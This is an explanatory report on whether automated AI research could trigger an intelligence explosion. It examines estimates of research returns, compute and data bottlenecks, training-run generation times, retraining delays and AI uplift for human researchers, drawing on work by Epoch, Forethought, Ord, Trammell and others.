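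The two Epoch estimates are broader and more recent. The earlier one comes from the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months. The later one is Ho's own, from February 2026. Progress may have sped up since 2023, which would explain part of the difference, but the newer estimates also depend more on guesses about training compute. Davidson and Houlden estimated that "effective" training compute, which combines the gains from more chips and better methods, grows about tenfold a year, while Ho now attributes about tenfold a year to better methods alone.

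The price of running a model that reaches a fixed score has fallen faster still, by between ninefold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score, according to a 2025 analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch. Better algorithms explain only part of this drop, because cheaper hardware contributes about 1.3-fold a year and sellers can also change their prices for commercial reasons.

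Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute in training. They train a small model for longer than usual, or have it learn from a larger model's answers. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, cutting running compute to a tenth this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing it. For open models, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone account for the 3.2-fold improvement in the table, which is close to the pretraining figure. Their estimate covers a short period and few models.

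### How quickly research effort grows

The denominator is just as uncertain. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues report that in these data the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Total headcount is a rough measure of research effort because it includes people such as lawyers and sales staff.

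Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown much more slowly, by about 23% a year. That rate would be the better measure if companies depended heavily on one another's ideas and on published research. But it describes what happens when the whole field expands, and a single company that automated its research would initially add to only part of the field.

Headcount also leaves out experiments. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than staff at most companies. To combine people and chips, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If another dollar spent on chips achieved more than another dollar spent on people, a well-run company would buy more chips until the difference disappeared. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more of that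 input. With two-thirds of spending going to compute, effort grows at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

or about 3.2-fold a year. The 1.3 corresponds to a 3.7-fold yearly rise in compute spending, and the 0.85 to OpenAI's staff growth.

Total spending is hard to use as a measure of effort because a dollar buys more computation every year and less of a researcher's time. Cunningham and colleagues know of no price index that fits this mixture. The formula above has the same problem, because the 1.3 measures spending on compute, not the amount of compute. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation every year, effort grows about 3.8-fold instead of 3.2-fold, which lowers *r* by about a seventh.

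The table below shows the *r* that each combination of growth rates implies.

| Efficiency gain per year | Sector-wide staff, up 23% a year | OpenAI staff, up 2.3-fold | Staff and compute, up 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 3.5-fold | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 6.3-fold | 8.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Tenfold | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

All but one of these values are above 1, but they range from 0.86 to 11. Cunningham and colleagues assume for their own calculation that efficiency, staff and chips all triple every year, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. Those growth rates are rounded, so the result can't show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

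Ho and Whitfill use counts of authors, which raise a related difficulty about whom to include. Modern computer vision relies partly on the transformer, which researchers first designed for translating text. A count limited to vision researchers leaves out the transformer's designers, while a broader count includes many people who contributed nothing to vision. As Chan and colleagues point out, leaving people out affects the estimate of *r* only if their number grew at a different rate from the number of people counted. The estimate could then be too high or too low.

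### Gains that came from compute or data

Chan and colleagues warn that these ratios are probably too high, because research and compute grew together. With a fixed stock of chips, methods that help only in large training runs would add less, and researchers could not keep running more experiments to find new ones. In the most pessimistic reading, only methods that help at every scale would count. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to such methods, which would make *r* about 0.1.

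The need for experiments reduces the return to extra thinking even if every method works at small scale. If pay makes up a third of research spending, 1% more researchers with the same chips raise effort by only about a third of a per cent. The return to labour alone is then a third of the values in the last column above, or 0.29 at the slowest rate of progress and about 0.66 at the fastest. Even fully automated research would not accelerate by itself at any of the rates in the table. This calculation is rough because the share may not stay at a third. The return could be higher if researchers learned more from each experiment, and would be lower if they ran out of experiments.

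Better data raises a similar problem. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If half of the measured growth in efficiency came from data that companies bought, the part of *r* due to better algorithms would be half as large. Whether this correction is right depends on whether AI could produce the data. Filtering web text appears to be a one-time gain, whereas AI could help create new practice problems and simulated environments for later stages of training. Creating those is part of the feedback loop, so its benefits should count in the numerator of *r* and its cost in the denominator. There are hardly any public estimates of what companies spend on data.

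Other errors make estimates of *r* too low. Estimates based on pretraining omit progress in later training and in tools for agents, even though the headcount often includes the people who work on these. New employees may also be less experienced than the early ones, in which case research effort has grown more slowly than headcount.

### Applying the estimates to AI researchers

A company can double the number of copies of a model without lowering their average ability, whereas hiring many new human researchers dilutes experience. An *r* based on human hiring could therefore understate what extra AI researchers would add. Duplicated work among identical copies would have the opposite effect, and the historical data don't show which effect is larger.

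The record also covers a period when some large improvements were easy to find. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. These gains can't be repeated. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but past growth can't show when.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost, which would also directly measure what extra AI researchers achieve. But an experiment lasting a few weeks would mainly measure λ. β can be observed only as a field advances and its next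 improvements get harder, so estimating *r* would still require data from a much longer period.

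## Compute and data as limits on automated research

As models need less compute to run, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. But those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a staff a million times larger might spend most of its time waiting for results.

Researchers have to test changes to a model's training because nobody can reliably predict their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured several well-known improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the improvements would together cut training compute by a factor of 21.7, but combining them cut it by a factor of only 7.9. A company with enough chips for 1,000 such tests a month can't run more by adding staff, though a larger staff can choose better tests and learn more from each.

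Whitfill and Wu describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, applied here to experiment compute, E, and research labour, L:

R = [s × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant s is the weight of compute. The table below shows how much research effort rises if the staff grows while experiment compute stays fixed, with s set at two-thirds, roughly compute's share of research spending.

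| Size of research staff | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 170 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1 | 1.5 | 100 | 170,000 |

At σ = 0, every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, so extra researchers add nothing. At σ = 0.5, adding researchers can raise research effort by at most half. At σ = 2.58, researchers replace most experiments with careful thinking.

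The condition for fully automated research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* would have to exceed 3 with these weights, which is more than past growth in staff and chips implies. If σ is below 1, the difficulty parameter β would have to be negative, meaning that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

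### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The total is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The documents list research and training separately, but Epoch combined them because it did not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

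Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the model would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. It is therefore fairly certain that most of the money went elsewhere, though the exact share is uncertain.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies had released.

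| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Some of the rest paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released, not for testing ideas. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

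A company behind the frontier could in principle skip many experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu draw no conclusion because the data cover three companies and have wide margins of error.

These numbers show that experiments are worth a great deal to companies at current prices, but not whether a much larger and cheaper research staff could manage with fewer experiments.

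### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out by looking at how the four AI companies in their data responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. A company that can easily use experiments in place of people should have reacted by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio constant, whatever the prices. If companies minimise their costs, then

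ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises sixfold at σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ = 0.

The dataset had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a commercial database and compute prices from cloud rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Fitting the equation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

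This calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. But models have grown enormously, and if an experiment has to be close in size to the latest model to be informative, the same chips now pay for far fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input to research is the number of near-frontier experiments:

number of experiments = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

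The factor x allows for extrapolation. If a run at a thousandth of the frontier's size predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000.

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and labour are strict complements. The result reversed because the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as models grew faster than chips improved. Companies spent a rising share of their money on compute throughout. This suggests that they were substituting compute for labour if the relevant price was falling, but that labour could not replace experiments if it was rising.

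Better algorithms do not relieve the shortage in the near-frontier version, because they raise the frontier that experiments have to match by as much as they improve what each experiment can achieve.

Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the σ of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 under which compute eventually limits growth. At 0.89, with the weights used above, adding researchers could never raise effort more than about 30-fold. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, and the margin of error extended below 1. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless say that the results were qualitatively similar in every case when they changed the sample or the way they calculated prices and wages.

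The near-frontier estimate was close to zero or negative in all of these checks, but it depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed, which it may well have. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI's research compute budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model took less compute to train than the one before.

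### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Whitfill and Wu's conclusions do not depend on the value of x, as long as it stays constant. But if AI researchers became better at extrapolating, x would rise, and a tenfold rise would help as much as having ten times as many chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research might improve the methods.

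Researchers can assess many improvements without extrapolating from small models to larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main design changes introduced between 2017 and 2023, such as new ways of normalising signals inside the network. Together, these changes saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, so an experiment using little compute would have revealed nearly everything about them.

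The transformer's value is harder to judge from small tests because its advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, the older design it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, compared with earlier estimates of 60 and of 20 to 50. Researchers running one small test would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value. They would have needed tests at several sizes to measure how the advantage grew.

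Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data and the compute used. It implied that companies with growing budgets should spend mostly on larger models and much less on additional data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested, where the two rules give similar results. Chan and colleagues nevertheless cite both teams' scaling laws as evidence that extrapolation works.

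The error wasted compute but was not disastrous. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, if companies followed the 2020 rule, correcting it cut the training compute they needed by a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023. They also raise a worse possibility, that a method could perform badly in small tests but well in large ones, and researchers who could run only small tests would discard it. Their study includes no example of such a method, but screening with small tests would hide any that exist.

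How much compute limits automated research therefore depends on the kind of research. An agent can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but a new architecture may need a series of ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, and show why such progress could stall. Suppose that a model's training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

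1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes initially use equal resources and AI reduces what the easier-to-test one needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. All further progress has to come from the process that is hard to test.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Compute may also limit the benefit of algorithms already discovered. Training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to estimates based on published models. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 100-fold when they combined the improvements they could measure on small models with published estimates for several others.

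Most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. They calculate that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, the move from the LSTM to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. With the corrected balance between model size and data and the other changes they studied, the total gain is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected balance account for 88% of that total.

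Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may be one discovery that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger models with the same modern design. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

If the supply of chips stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. With T for training compute and C for capability, the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues use is

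C = min(A, T) × T

The usual model is C = A × T. In the table below, A starts at 1 and triples every year, while T starts at 10.

| Year | C = A × T, compute fixed | C = min(A, T) × T, compute fixed | Either formula, compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| 3 | 270 | 100 | 7,290 |
| 4 | 810 | 100 | 65,610 |

With fixed compute, capability stalls at T², or 100. While compute grows, both formulas give the same numbers, so an analyst who had seen only a period of rapid growth could not tell which was right.

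That difficulty may explain an earlier result that seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, tested whether newer models gain more from scale than older ones and found the effect negligible. But it relied on statistics from existing models, in which newer designs mostly came with larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues varied design and size separately, which is better evidence that the effect exists. They provide weaker evidence of its magnitude, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and the factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond that size.

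Large gains are possible on fixed chips even if the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, notes that if algorithms help more at larger scales, the same innovation can raise capabilities more for a company with a larger budget. A company still using LSTMs in 2023 would have made a several-hundredfold gain at once by switching to transformers, without buying any chips. Automated researchers might find another design with that kind of advantage at today's scale. But one such discovery would bring only a one-time rise, and sustained acceleration would require more of them at shorter and shorter intervals.

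Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because compute was growing. While compute budgets rose every year, researchers had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount, and they could not have tested methods that work only at scales still out of reach. If chips were scarce for a long time, or if a company told its AI to improve itself on existing hardware, research might shift towards methods that make better use of small runs. These methods would also take less compute to test.

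This reply is reasonable, so past data could understate what automated research would achieve on fixed compute. But academic researchers have long worked with small budgets and had good reason to look for such methods. The gain of less than 100-fold on small models is at most about 1.5-fold a year. Many more researchers with the same aim could do better, though no one knows by how much.

### Better algorithms or better data

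Training data could limit the loop in a similar way, especially if most algorithmic progress has come from improvements in data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gain from replacing GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a much later open model, and compared it with the gain from better data. For data from GPT-2's era, they used OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole internet, and its makers trained a program to predict which texts would improve a model. Better data contributed more than better design, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

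Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the progress to the transformer instead. The two findings can be reconciled, because the transformer dates from 2017 and the data comparison starts in 2019. Once everyone used transformers, the remaining design changes brought fairly small savings, so data could account for much of the later progress. The size of the data effect is still disputed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the claimed gain for the study's own new collection was tenfold.

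Millidge himself thought in 2025 that real algorithmic progress had begun to matter more. He mentioned new architectures, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He added that reinforcement learning had started to work partly because earlier training on better data had made models good enough to succeed sometimes.

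Even if AI selects the training data, testing whether one selection is better than another requires training models, which uses experiment compute. Selection also doesn't increase the amount of text available. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028.

Some ways of saving compute make the data shortage worse. Mixture-of-experts models need less computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. According to the lecture slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), their need for data grows with their total number of parameters, not just the number in use, and repeating text in training harms their performance more. However, Cunningham and colleagues report an argument by Anson Ho and others that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same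 data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

### When AI produces its own training data

In mathematics and programming, companies have worked around the data shortage by having a model generate many attempts at a problem, using a program to check which are correct, and training the model on those. The supply of this data depends on chips and good problems rather than human writers. People also do not need to demonstrate the solutions, which they could not do for problems beyond their ability.

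AI research partly fits this pattern, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves. Each check is an experiment, though, and experiments differ in how much compute they need. Data for learning to do AI research could therefore be plentiful for research that takes little compute to test and scarce for the rest, so a shortage of compute could also limit the supply of data.

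Other fields have no quick way to check results. In biology, for example, Chan and colleagues say progress might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. More chips would let a model propose more drugs but would not make cells or patients respond any faster.

Feedback of this kind limits what AI can do in the wider economy more than it limits the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating. That seems plausible for AI research alone, since AI can practise the skills the loop needs inside a data centre.

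## How long each round of improvement takes

Even with enough chips and data, AI needs time to improve its successor. A better training method speeds up research only after a company has trained a model with it, tested the model and put it to work. Ord calls this delay the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics for the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

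The standard equation leaves out the generation time. In it, the growth of A depends on the level of A at the same moment, so each improvement helps with the next one as soon as it exists. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near its speaker. The volume rises in steps because sound takes time to cross the room, but at 30 metres each step lasts only a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation works well. By contrast, steps in AI research can last months or years.

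### Infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

If every round takes the same time, A cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains are. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

The table compares two invented cases that both start at A = 1. In the first, every round takes six months, and the factor by which A improves doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. In the second, every round adds 1 to A but takes half as long as the one before.

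| Rounds completed | Six-month rounds: time | Level of A | Halving rounds: time | Level of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 | 9 months | 3 |
| 3 | 18 months | 64 | 10.5 months | 4 |
| 4 | 24 months | 1,024 | 11.25 months | 5 |
| 10 | 60 months | 36 quadrillion | 11.99 months | 11 |

The halving rounds add up to twelve months, so A reaches infinity at the end of the first year, whereas with six-month rounds it never does. After 20 halving rounds, with thirty seconds of that year left, A is only 21. Almost all of the growth happens in rounds too short for any real process. Over any period that could actually occur, the case that reaches infinity is therefore the less impressive one.

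Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and A grows without bound. A slight difference in how quickly the rounds shorten can determine whether the total is finite. If the nth round takes 6/n months, the total is infinite, but if it takes 6/n^1.01 months, the total is about 50 years.

Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI that speeds up computer hardware meets both conditions. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes half a year. If this pattern continues, an unlimited number of doublings fits within four years. That pace requires chip factories to deliver a new generation of chips in days and eventually in seconds.

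### Between exponential and infinite growth

In the standard equation, dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 leads to infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power. More generally, dA/dt could be any function f(A). Climbing from A to A + dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

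If A grows at a rate f(A) that stays positive, A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity is finite. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral equals 1. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, it is infinite.

The equation dA/dt = A log A falls between these. Its growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A grows faster than exponentially. The integral is still infinite, so A is finite on every date. In the following illustration, A starts at 10 in each case and initially grows at a rate of 2.7-fold a year.

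| Level of A | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A log₁₀ A | dA/dt = A²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 10,000 | 6.9 years | 3.2 years | 0.999 years |
| 100 million | 16 years | 4.8 years | Just under 1 year |
| 10 quadrillion | 35 years | 6.4 years | Just under 1 year |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 1 year |

In the middle case, the number of zeros in A takes another 1.6 years to double. Such growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, for example because they learned a little from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

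Few continuous equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, and a little duplication or growing difficulty would be enough to push progress out of this range. But such growth is normal when improvement comes in rounds of fixed length. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Its values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If the improvements fed back continuously instead, A would reach infinity in the time one round takes.

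This makes it harder to tell from early data where an acceleration is heading. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an analyst using the standard equation would conclude that A would reach infinity in a finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and would never become infinite.

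The choice of measure also matters when judging whether progress would reach infinity by a finite date. The Epoch Capabilities Index and its exponential would reach infinity on the same date, if at all, so analysts can use either. METR's time horizon is more misleading because it would become infinite for a model that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses, even if that model were still poor at other work.

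### What determines the generation time today

The generation time depends on what is being improved. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, takes seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

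Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important delay. In their example of accelerating progress, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks. Unless training runs became much shorter, each would have to deliver a 64-fold improvement to keep up. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs limit progress.

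Epoch AI found that training time for 38 leading language models released since 2020 grew about 1.4-fold a year. It expected this growth to end around 2027, because a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later. Starting later leaves less time to train but lets the developer use better algorithms and chips. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run of length L that ends on a given date has a value proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest at L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months.

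By the same formula, if automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would be about one month. Faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs, although the formula cannot show whether a month is long enough to train a much better model.

Experiments also take time that extra chips cannot remove, because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell (2026) calls this serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips.

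Testing finished models adds to the generation time, so government testing requirements could lengthen it. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluations before companies use new AI systems internally. If an evaluation took four weeks, each round that involved a new model would take at least four weeks. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

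### Does retraining block an acceleration?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. It assumes that AI already does all the research and that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In the growth equations, this means 1/(λ−β) = 5.

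To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is greater if the acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace, the company would need two.

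In practice, research and training overlap, so the delay is smaller than in this argument, which assumes that one follows the other. The argument also assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time, which may not hold if too many of the steps must happen in sequence.

Halving training time this way takes six doublings of software efficiency. Cutting a three-month run to under six days takes four halvings, so efficiency would have to double 24 times, a 17-million-fold improvement. Software might reach its efficiency limits before training runs became that short.

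A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI suddenly takes over all research when training runs still last 100 days. Half of the company's training compute then goes into finding better algorithms and half into further training. The next table shows how long A takes to reach infinity in this model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day initial run | With retraining, 30-day initial run |
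|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The last row is an extreme case, because software also starts out doubling every two weeks instead of every five or six. Retraining roughly triples the duration if the initial training run takes 100 days and roughly doubles it if the run takes 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are already short when it starts or companies find large improvements that need no retraining.

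The large difference between the two calculations comes from how suddenly automation arrives. If AI takes over research gradually, companies can shorten their training runs as it does. Epoch's trend shows runs getting longer so far, but its formula suggests that they would get shorter once algorithms improved much faster. The results for 30-day runs may therefore be more realistic.

Even these may understate the delay from training new models from scratch. In the spreadsheet, the company keeps adding training to the same model, and each addition helps with research immediately. A reaches infinity because the spreadsheet has no minimum generation time. A company that trained each model from scratch would lose the earlier training and have to wait for every run to finish.

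### Improving a model without retraining it

Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model. Better instructions and tools take effect almost at once, as do methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. Repeated post-training, which continues training a model after the long first stage, takes longer but is still quicker than starting again. The table's column without retraining shows the extreme case in which all progress comes from improving existing models.

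Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go. A weak base model probably limits what later training can add. Ord's point about fast loops also applies here. A company might make several quick rounds of improvement to one model, use up most of the gains, and then need a long training run before the next series. The average rate of progress would depend on how much of the total gain came from the quick rounds and how much from the long training runs.

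Making training more efficient is a more general way to save time, because it can shorten every later training run. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish a run sooner cannot also use that gain to train a more capable model.

### What the delay changes

Growth can be faster than exponential even if every round of improvement takes a fixed time, such as a year. This happens when each round makes AI researchers so much more productive that the next proportional gain is larger. In the simple model, this is the case when *r* is above 1. The fixed delay slows growth and prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time.

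A minimum time per round can also turn accelerating growth into growth at a fast but constant rate. Suppose that each round improves A by 50%, the first takes a year, and every later one takes 10% less time than the last. Without a minimum, A reaches infinity after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after a little over nine years, when A is about 17,000 times its starting level. From then on, A grows about 130-fold a year. At the end of year ten, it is about 650,000 times its starting level.

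Ord finds a sequence like this plausible, followed by a phase in which growth slows as AI approaches some upper limit. The sequence depends on his assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the gains grew from round to round, growth would keep accelerating after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

Trammell shows how a limit on the speed of research could prevent those growing gains. In his example, engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity can't finish in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, build and test several improvements in turn. Better simulators would let them test more ideas at once. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for dividing work among them and combining the results.

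If this technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, growth accelerates, though less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but an *r* above 1 would not be enough to keep that rate rising indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though he says hardly anyone has studied how quickly this technology improves.

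Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that self-improvement will probably not set off an intelligence explosion. But he warns that AI could make research dangerously fast even if progress did not keep accelerating. If AI made progress ten times as fast and had no further effect, each year would bring what would otherwise have taken a decade.

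## How much AI raises the output of human researchers

People at the leading companies still decide which AI research to do, so AI's effect on the pace of that research depends largely on how much more they achieve with AI than without it. Researchers call this factor uplift. Published values range from below 1 to 13, largely because they measure different things.

Faster coding improves AI only through a series of steps. It produces more changes to a company's software, and someone has to review and merge them. The merged code lets researchers run more experiments, some experiments lead to useful findings, and some findings make the next model better. Part of the gain can disappear at each step, and most studies measure only the first two.

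### What faster coding does for research

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time on coding, AI makes coding five times as fast, and nothing else changes. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 68, with 8 hours of coding and 60 of everything else, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Speed of coding | Coding is 20% of research time | 40% | 80% |
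|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 5 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.7 | 5 |

After the fivefold speed-up, coding takes only 12% of the researcher's time, so doubling its speed to ten times the original raises the researcher's output by just 6%.

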